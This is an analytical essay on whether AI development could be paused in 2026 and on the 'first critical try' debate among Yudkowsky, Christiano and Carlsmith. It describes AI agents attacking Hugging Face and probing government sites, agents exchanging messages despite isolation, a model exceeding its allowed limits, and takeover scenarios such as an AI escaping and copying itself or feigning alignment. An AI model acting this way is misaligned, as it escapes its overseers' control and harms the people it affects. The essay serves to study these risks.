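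Governments could also hide sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that inspectors would struggle to find data centres under water, or training spread over many small clusters. Whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still expose either. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state projects probably didn't exist yet, but expected them to appear as governments came to see AI as a source of military and political power. Even a rumour of such a project could break a treaty, because each side would have to choose between trusting the other and starting a secret project of its own.

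Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, create a different problem. In late 2025 Epoch AI estimated that they trailed the best models by about three months on average, while the UK AI Security Institute put the gap at four to eight months. These estimates are now a year old and depend heavily on standard tests, which may overstate the abilities of models whose developers prepared for them.

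If a closed model became dangerous and the gap between closed and open models stayed the same, anyone could download an equivalent three to eight months later. People would have to persuade the developers of open models to stop before then. After that, a ban on training would come too late, and governments would have to control who runs AI as well as who trains it. Chip controls would still limit how many copies one person could run.

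AI that can do research causes a similar problem, since it could find more efficient algorithms without a large training run. Scher and colleagues therefore want the halt to begin before such AI exists. Counting human experts also becomes a less reliable check as companies give more of their research to AI. Their plan could therefore pass its own point of no return while a much more intrusive plan was still possible.

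### Companies that stopped themselves

In 2026 several AI companies showed that they could pause their own work. That is different from a government being able to stop the companies under its authority, or governments being able to stop each other. If the rivals in Kokotajlo's example are in another country, a company's pause doesn't help unless the rivals pause too.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI slowed its training in August after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI paused training in September, for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that month that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was allowed to do.

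Training resumed on 1 October, with the models cut off from the internet. OpenAI has since built a central system that can stop any of its research models within 35 seconds, as The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes. A model can't produce output without this system's permission, and if the system fails, the most advanced research models stop working. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI can still turn off the AI systems it knows about, but no evidence that it would leave them off for a year.

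Anthropic announced its own measures on 30 November. It postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and put new frontier releases on hold. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic must now also wait 14 days before using a new model that advances the frontier to develop later models, except for safety work. Amodei presented these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

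The postponement may achieve very little. Eli Lifland (2026), of Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that a six-week delay to training pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so the model can use better methods when its training begins. He expects more from the 14-day wait, which would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of fastest progress.

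Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right, since a delay can hurt one company a lot without slowing the whole field much. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October and says the latest ranks first on an index of coding agents.

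OpenAI has complained about the same problem, saying that the September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it didn't know whether its rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). A company willing to stop if its rivals did still has a reason to continue when it can't check what they are doing.

Outside inspectors could help with this. In September Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees, and OpenAI promised the same. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the promises but says neither company has given the full access it promised, partly to protect its trade secrets.

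Anthropic had also made it easier for itself to continue. In February, Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. With the leading companies only months apart, it could use that condition to avoid pausing most of the time. In November Anthropic delayed its next model without such a lead, which was more than its policy required. But it has just sold shares to the public, which will probably make another, longer delay harder.

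### Governments and the companies under them

Amodei (2026) has asked governments to require what companies won't do alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, proposed evaluators inside every leading company, coordination among democratic countries and talks with authoritarian ones. He linked the plan to an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*.

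*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) then set out what Congress should put into law. Under the proposal, regulators could block training and internal use as well as releases. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later models, and an agency could extend the wait. Lifland estimates that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. He supports the proposal but wants a longer wait.

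They disagree more about how to set the general speed. Amodei would block models that pass certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety, though he hasn't proposed any levels. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A regulator can check a cap by counting chips and hours, whereas Amodei's rule requires judging how safe a model is, which nobody can yet do reliably. But a cap slows careful and careless companies equally and gives neither a reason to improve its safeguards.

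Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length without addressing how to align the officials who would control it. He also expects large companies to write the rules in a way that shuts out new competitors. Amodei would apply the law only to the leading developers, which partly answers the objection about competitors but not the one about officials. Lifland concedes that officials would have to make disputed judgements, but thinks that is better than leaving those judgements to companies with money at stake.

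OpenAI's own plan, also published on 30 November, calls for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. These limits could rise as safety methods improve. La Notizia's *Superintelligenza, OpenAI chiede limiti alle capacità dell'IA* notes that the plan proposes common standards for the industry but no law. A company that ignored the standards would face no legal penalty.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further than Amodei. They have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Neither the ban nor Amodei's outline is law.

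The White House has chosen voluntary measures. On 29 September Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. A few days earlier he had said the country would not put "brakes" on AI. Congress and the president could still stop American companies from developing it.

The European Union has binding powers over AI developers, but less AI development happens there. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and order it to restrict or withdraw a model in Europe. This gives large companies a strong reason to obey, but a company could leave the European market and continue training in California. The Act also exempts systems built only for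 military use, so it wouldn't cover a defence ministry's project even inside the Union.

### Governments and each other

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. But in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add safeguards because he wanted to keep the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

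Neither side has agreed to limit training or admit inspectors. But arms-control agreements often begin with small steps that build trust, and Scher and colleagues would start their treaty the same way. A warning channel could help if one country's AI got out of control and the other mistook it for an attack, but it couldn't stop either country from building the AI.

The United States needs China's agreement if making AI safe takes longer than American companies' lead lasts. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. In September he wrote that "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. By his figures, the United States probably can't take that much time alone without losing its lead.

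Amodei wants to lengthen the American lead by restricting China's access to chips and foreign data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that an international agreement may not be necessary if export controls and very strong computer security preserve that lead. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is already more useful than it looks, because a Chinese company that caught up might not advance AI much further by itself.

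Lifland expects safe superintelligence to require many years of slower progress, more than any plausible lead would allow. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if China refused, and then as slowly as the United States could go without falling behind. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

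Amodei's worry is reasonable, but it applies mainly to a long pause. If the United States leads by six to 12 months, a three-month pause would leave it three to nine months ahead, and it could learn whether China was willing to negotiate. The greater difficulty is that China might reasonably doubt a pause that American companies could end whenever they liked. Inspections would help, but they would take longer than three months to arrange.

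### Estimates of the time left

Public estimates of the time left often refer to different events. Amodei estimated that a swarm of agents might take over the internet in six to 12 months, or between March and September 2027. He based this on how much faster AI had been improving since the summer and how fanatically the agents in the July attack had pursued their goal. He assumed that capabilities would keep growing while alignment stayed about as poor as it was in July. That assumption may be too pessimistic if the new monitoring works. The damage he described, possibly hundreds of billions of dollars, would be a terrible accident but not necessarily a permanent loss of control.

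In November he wrote that AI might soon be able to build its own successor without human help, but he gave no date. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for automated AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033. Those forecasts date from 2025, before the faster progress that Amodei describes, so the earlier dates probably deserve more weight now.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, gave members of Congress a shorter estimate of "maybe a year". His expertise is a reason to take the warning seriously, but legislators can't decide what to do from the number alone. If AI becomes dangerous in a year, there could be time to pass an emergency law, but a treaty with inspections would be much harder to complete.

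If a halt has to begin before AI can do its own research, and governments need two years to negotiate it and locate the chips, the latest they could start preparing is between 2026 and 2031, depending on which forecast from 2025 is right. If frightened leaders could prepare in six months, they could start as late as mid-2027 even under the earliest forecast.

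## What becomes of the claim that there are no retries

The no-retries premise is that developers have to align AI on the first critical try. This is easiest to picture if a single powerful system is switched on one day, but Kokotajlo's point of no return doesn't depend on such a day. People could lose the ability to correct AI over several years, through dependence, persuasion or a race between developers, and then it is unclear what would count as the first critical try.

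### Yudkowsky's premise

Yudkowsky gave the best-known version of this claim in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, a June 2022 essay. He accepted that people can learn from weaker AI systems, because they survive the mistakes. But he argued that at some level of ability an unaligned system would kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from the mistake. One of his examples of that level was a system that could get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the computers it hacked.

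He didn't call the problem unsolvable. He thought that if people could go back four years every time an AI destroyed the world, they would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked. He also thought they faced a deadline, because five other developers would be able to destroy the world two years after the first could. In his view, either constraint alone would threaten humanity, whether a deadline with unlimited safe retries or a single try with unlimited time.

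Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restated the premise in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They called the central difficulty "the gap between before and after", a passage that former OpenAI employee Steven Adler (2025) quotes in his review. Before the gap, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals. After it, a superintelligence that tried to kill everyone would succeed. Researchers can test their ideas only before the gap but need them to work after it.

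In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who wants to make a co-worker, Bob, dictator of the country and first lets him play dictator of a small town to see whether he abuses the power. The town's residents can still beat him up and refuse him the job. Once he commands the army, he has options that the trial never gave him. Researchers could try to fool a weak AI into thinking it had a real chance to take over, but the AI they are worried about would not fall for the trick.

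The example leaves out the jobs in between. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, argued that today's training methods don't require one big leap from weak to strong systems, because developers keep training as AI gradually improves. If Bob had already been mayor, governor and minister, there would be a much longer record to judge, though somebody could have removed him from any of those jobs.

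Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2026, complaining that people kept misreading the premise as a claim that nobody can learn anything from earlier AI. In *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, he explained that the single try applies to the whole project, not to each step. For example, the founder of a shoe company can redesign the shoe many times but gets only one try at making that company succeed.

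His longer example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications France began building in 1929. French commanders thought a German army would need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, which would give France time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans came through faster than that. France had fought many battles before and could lose a few more, but it couldn't go back to 1929 and extend the line.

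### What the worry depends on

Joe Carlsmith had already asked what the phrase means. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) starts with the example of drinking from a bottle of water. Anyone who takes a sip is relying on the water not being poisoned, and can't learn from the mistake if it is. The sip is therefore a critical try, but nobody worries about it because poison is so unlikely.

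Existential failures by definition allow no retries, so the lack of retries can't be what makes AI special. A scientist who does a small experiment near a supervolcano also gets no second chance if the experiment somehow sets off an eruption that kills everyone. The important questions are how likely the failure is and whether people can learn enough from trials that they would survive. Engineers landed people on the Moon on the first attempt because they had practised on problems that were similar enough and much less dangerous.

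Carlsmith also distinguished being unsure whether an AI is safe from needing skill to make it safe. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new AI is only pretending to be aligned. Its training method may in fact never produce such pretence, in which case even a careless release would be safe. But the developer doesn't know that, so releasing the AI would still be an appalling gamble.

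Christiano accepted in 2022 that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try. He rejected the idea that they can't learn about it beforehand, since researchers can build small models that fail in instructive ways and improve their tools for looking inside AI systems. He worried more that nothing forces a company to solve alignment before it builds something dangerous, since it can sell valuable AI without doing so. He thought this made the institutional problem "vastly harder" but had a much smaller effect on the scientific one.

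Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he never said people would learn nothing. One of them, commenting on *Irretrievability*, compared the argument to a painter who asks whether she will sell enough paintings to cover the rent, and who isn't helped by being told that selling paintings brings in money. Another commenter answered that the real disagreement is about how much of what people learn from weak systems carries over to strong ones, and that the essay doesn't settle this. That seems right, since the historical examples show that lessons sometimes fail to carry over, but not how often this will happen with AI.

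The evidence so far comes from before the gap. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* notes that AI has improved in smaller steps than some people feared, so researchers have been able to adjust their methods as they go. The attack on Hugging Face gave them one chance to do this, but the agents involved had no realistic way to disempower humanity.

Yudkowsky expects some of the worst problems to appear only in very capable systems. For instance, an AI can't deceive its developers by behaving well until it understands them well enough. Christiano replied that researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, he argued, the later problems hardly matter, and if they succeed, they can see those problems and work on them. His reply is good as long as deception appears in systems that are still weak enough to study safely.

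### Carlsmith's four kinds of advantage

To find the first critical try, Carlsmith looked for the time when AI would first have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that an AI, or a set of AIs, would succeed in disempowering humanity if it tried. From then on, people are safe only if the AI chooses not to try. He distinguished four kinds of decisive strategic advantage, and the examples below partly follow his.

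| Advantage | Meaning | Example | How hard it is to prevent, in Carlsmith's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI could take over without help from other AIs | A company's newest model could defeat every army and every rival AI | Possible to prevent if the rest of the world stays strong enough |
| Coordination | Several AIs could take over together, and are able to coordinate | The AIs that run several countries' defences could all change sides at once | Harder, because people may need some AIs to restrain others |
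| Short-term correlation | Several AIs could disempower people by seeking power separately within a short time | A war breaks out, and dozens of AIs each seize what they can within days | Harder still, because the AIs don't need to communicate |
| Long-term correlation | Several AIs could do the same over a longer time | One AI escapes and copies itself across a country's data centres, and six months later an unrelated AI does this elsewhere | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to deal with each escape |

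Preventing a unilateral advantage can create a coordination advantage. A country might need a superhuman AI to defend its networks against a superhuman hacker, and a company might need a second AI to supervise an assistant whose work no human can follow. All of these systems together might then be able to take over, even though no single one could. Carlsmith thought this outcome likely if AI development continues unabated, but not certain, because some of the defence could come from humans or from simpler software that people can check.

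People could also try to keep the AIs from communicating. OpenAI tried this before the attack on Hugging Face, and its agents found a way to exchange messages anyway. Those agents were far from superhuman, so it's hard to be confident that people could isolate much more capable ones.

A commenter on Carlsmith's post, titotal, thought the phrase "first critical try" should be dropped. Nobody can tell in advance which try is critical, and it isn't obvious whether an AI needs a 50%, 90% or 99% chance of winning for its release to count as one. The AI may not know either, and an overcautious AI could pass up a chance it would have won. People would then survive their first critical try with a hostile system still running.

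Carlsmith had conceded much of this in a footnote. He expected there might be no definite first time, only a series of systems, each more likely to succeed than the last. He also pointed out that getting the first critical try right doesn't remove the later ones. If each of 50 powerful systems independently carries a 2% risk of catastrophe, the chance of getting through all 50 without one is about 36%.

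### A critical try without any such advantage

Another commenter, Linch, argued that critical tries and decisive advantages are separate ideas. Suppose society makes unaligned AI systems integral to the world economy and discovers the mistake five years later, when it is too late to undo. The decision to depend on those systems was a critical try, even if none of them could have won a fight against humanity at the time.

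Linch also doubted that AI systems would need violence to get what they wanted. Clever people without scruples often take money from others legally, through payday loans, casinos and overpriced warranties. The damage stays limited partly because clever people aren't that much cleverer than everyone else, but the difference could be much larger with AI.

Carlsmith could reply that AI systems the whole economy depends on probably do have a decisive advantage, since people would lose if enough of those systems began to seek power at about the same time. This is true of many versions of Linch's example. But in gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, people lose their influence without any AI trying to take it. A definition that asks what would happen if AI tried to take over doesn't cover that case well.

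Linch's critical try is also hard to date. If people could still have replaced the AI systems in year 3 had they known about the problem, they had three years to check for it and didn't. If replacing the systems was already impossible within weeks, only the original decision mattered. And if nobody could have discovered the problem by year 3, being able to replace the systems was of little use.

In *What if AI is developed only slowly, and it slowly integrates with society?*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect more and more power to pass to AI systems. They place the "point of no return" at the time when any collection of those systems could take the planet's resources for itself. That is close to the latest possible date for a point of no return in Kokotajlo's sense. If power has been passing to AI for years by then, people may have lost their last good chance to stop it long before that date.

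### The premise restated

Combining Yudkowsky's account of the whole project as one try with Linch's example gives a different premise. People can correct individual AI systems many times, but there is only one period in which correction works, and it ends at the point of no return. Correction here means the entire process of noticing a failure, finding the cause, persuading the people in charge to act, and checking that the change has worked.

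In Yudkowsky's own version, the period ends when AI becomes strong enough to kill everyone. Under the restated premise, it could end while AI is much weaker, for example because people have come to depend on the existing systems.

An exchange about asteroids in the comments on *Irretrievability* illustrates the difference. If people can launch a mission, watch the result and launch another before the asteroid arrives, its arrival sets a time limit, which may leave room for several tries, one or none. If the only defence is a shield close to Earth, using it is a critical try, because nobody finds out whether it works until the asteroid hits it. AI as Yudkowsky describes it is like the shield case, while under the restated premise it is more like the case that allows several missions.

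The try is then made by society as a whole rather than by a single laboratory. A careful developer could align its own systems perfectly and still see the period of human influence end because other developers, regulators or voters didn't respond. Equally, one company's badly aligned system doesn't have to be fatal if others can contain it and learn from it.

A society can also fail by doing nothing. If companies are already replacing staff with AI and the experts are retiring, a government that waits for better evidence is using up the time it has to act. In the usual version of the claim, somebody has to launch the fatal system, so refusing to launch it is safe. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* suggests that people might come to treat AI like nuclear power, with strict safety rules, perhaps after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, but describes it as more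 plausible that gradual adoption would make everyone dismiss concerns as alarmist. Years without a catastrophe are a fair reason for calm if the danger would have become visible by now, but not if people are losing the ability to respond.

The period may end without anyone noticing. Yudkowsky's example of an invisible failure is the Mars Observer, an $813 million spacecraft that NASA launched in 1992 and lost contact with three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. One reader pointed out that no sensor had detected the build-up, so the engineers couldn't have known there was anything to correct.

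Under the restated premise, people can still learn from earlier failures and use what they learn to improve the next correction. But a faulty correction can also prevent further corrections. The Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when NASA sent it new battery software in November 1982. The update overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, so the lander could no longer receive instructions, and NASA never regained contact. A government that put AI in charge of detecting faults in other AI would run a similar risk, because a fault in the detector could hide faults in the other systems.

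### Correction cycles

Some invented numbers show how a society that can try again may still run out of tries. Suppose one cycle of correction takes six months, and each cycle has a 0.4 chance of bringing the danger under control for good. If the cycles are independent and there is time for *n* complete ones before the point of no return, the chance that they all fail is

P(total failure) = (1 − 0.4)^*n* = 0.6^*n*.

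A 24-month window has room for four cycles, so the chance of total failure is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. A nine-month window has room for only one, because the second would finish three months too late, so the chance of total failure is 60%. People are equally competent in both cases and can survive any single failed cycle, but they are more than four times as likely to fail completely in the shorter window.

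Delay does more harm when the window is short. If people take four months to agree that there is a problem, three cycles still fit in the 24-month window, and the chance of total failure rises from 13% to 22%. Failure is certain in the nine-month window because there is no time left for even one cycle.

Faster institutions can make up for some of this. If people could complete a cycle in three months with the same chance of success, three cycles would fit into the nine-month window, and the chance of total failure would fall from 60% to 22%. A rushed correction would probably be less likely to succeed. But much of the six months might be spent waiting for a committee or arguing over access to a company's records, and people could act in advance to shorten those delays.

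The weakest assumption is that the cycles are independent. After a failure, the next attempt may be more likely to succeed because people have learned from it, or less likely because the cause of the failure remains. In the table below, only the chances for later cycles vary. The first cycle always has a 0.4 chance of success, so the nine-month result stays the same.

| What happens after a failed cycle | Total failure in 9 months | Total failure in 24 months |
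|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes, and the cycles are independent | 60% | 13% |
| People learn, and the chance of success rises by 0.1 each time | 60% | 4% |
| AI gets harder to correct, and the chance falls by 0.1 each time | 60% | 30% |
| The problem is either fairly easy (0.7 per cycle) or hard (0.1), with equal probability | 60% | 33% |
| The problem is either easy (0.8 per cycle) or impossible (0), with equal probability | 60% | 50% |

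In the last two rows, nobody knows at the start how hard the problem is, and each failure makes it more likely that the problem is hard. If a cycle's chance of success is either 0.7 or 0.1, three failed cycles raise the probability that the problem is the hard kind from 50% to 96%, and the fourth cycle has only about a 12% chance of working. Someone who assumed the cycles were independent would still expect a 40% chance.

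Politics can also link the cycles. If a minister or a large company blocks one correction, they will probably block the next. Four attempts to persuade one determined opponent are much less likely to produce a correction than four attempts that each depend on a different person.

Extra time therefore helps much more if people learn from their failures than if the problem may be beyond them. Lengthening the window from nine months to 24 cuts the chance of total failure by 56 percentage points when each failure teaches people something, but by only ten in the last row, where the problem may be too hard for them. Most of the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky could be described this way. Christiano expects early failures to be informative, while Yudkowsky expects most corrections that work on weak systems to stop working on strong ones.

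### Whether the restated premise is too weak

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone will die. The restated premise is far from enough to establish this by itself. If each cycle had a 90% chance of success, all four cycles in a 24-month window would fail only once in 10,000 times. For all four to have a 92% chance of failing, each cycle's chance of success would have to be only about 2%. Yudkowsky and Soares's arguments that alignment is that difficult are separate from the lack of retries.

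Many other decisions are irreversible. Nobody could realistically remove electricity or the internet from the world economy, but few people think that this alone made adopting either a mistake. A review in Lawfare says the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would really win, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The restated premise mainly concerns the third question, and it makes the answer depend on institutions at least as much as on AI.

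Having only one try doesn't make success unlikely, either. A reader of *Irretrievability* pointed out that Germany had only one try at its plan for invading France, and the plan worked. Another reader asked whether an AI that rebels would also have only one try. It might, but if it failed, a different AI could try later. People would then have to defeat every attempt, unless they used a failure to stop anyone from building such systems.

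Yudkowsky and Soares would probably object that the restated premise is too hopeful. The supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies considers the idea that several superintelligences could police one another, and replies that people would have only one try at making that work. Adler applies the same reasoning to a plan to detect misalignment early and switch the system off, since the detection and the switch would have to work the first time they were needed. He says he is torn, because he feels that such a plan should make things at least somewhat safer.

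The claim that there are no retries is a strong objection to a scheme that nobody can test until everything depends on it, but a weaker one to a process that people use all the time. A regulator that has already stopped several companies from releasing unsafe models knows which of its powers work, and a company that practises shutting down its models will find out if a switch is broken. Such practice can't show either of them how the process would cope with an AI that was trying to defeat it. Only some cycles test that, so the number of useful cycles may be smaller than the number that fit into the window.

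### Partial recoveries

The claim that the period happens only once may also be too strong. In Yudkowsky's version everybody dies, so nothing can be recovered, but people who lose their influence gradually are still alive and may get some of it back. Even a country that can no longer manage without AI could break up the firm that supplies it.

By the formal definition, a large recovery means that the point of no return hadn't passed. But a smaller recovery can come after it has passed. Suppose people's influence falls to 5% of what it is today and later climbs back to 20%, and the chosen threshold is 50%. The point of no return has still passed, but people have four times as much influence as they had at the worst moment, so it would be wrong to tell them that nothing they do matters.

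There may also be several periods of correction that end at different times. People might first lose the ability to stop companies from training stronger models, then three years later the ability to keep AI out of the army, and ten years after that the ability to vote a government out. Linch similarly said that whether humanity gets one critical try or many depends on how many such transitions there are and which of them people can prevent. Yudkowsky's premise fits best if the transitions come close together, or if one of them decides everything else.

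Partial recovery is a poor basis for planning, though, because people might regain influence over wages and housing but not over decisions about more powerful AI. If a later system could then kill everyone, the recovery would have improved people's lives without making them much safer.

### Making the period longer

Carlsmith responds to the premise by trying to avoid some critical tries. He thinks people should aim for a world in which no single AI could take over, by spreading power widely and improving defences as fast as AI improves. He is fairly hopeful about avoiding unilateral advantages this way, and less hopeful about avoiding advantages that several AIs hold together. Not building superhuman AI would avoid all four kinds.

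In the invented example, stronger defences would lengthen the window. If better network security and closer monitoring delayed the point of no return from nine months to 24, the chance of total failure would fall from 60% to 13% if the cycles were independent. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano argued that aligned systems could also reduce the danger by speeding up alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and taking up opportunities that a hostile AI would otherwise use to grow. None of these actions would have to be decisive on its own.

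Yudkowsky thinks any AI able to stop every other developer from building a dangerous system would itself be powerful enough to be dangerous. But gaining another 15 months doesn't require stopping everyone forever. A weaker AI could find flaws in other companies' models, or help inspectors check how a data centre is using its chips.

Defences built on AI have the drawback of increasing dependence on AI. A country that hands its network security to several competing AI systems becomes harder for any one of them to overpower, but also less able to do without them.
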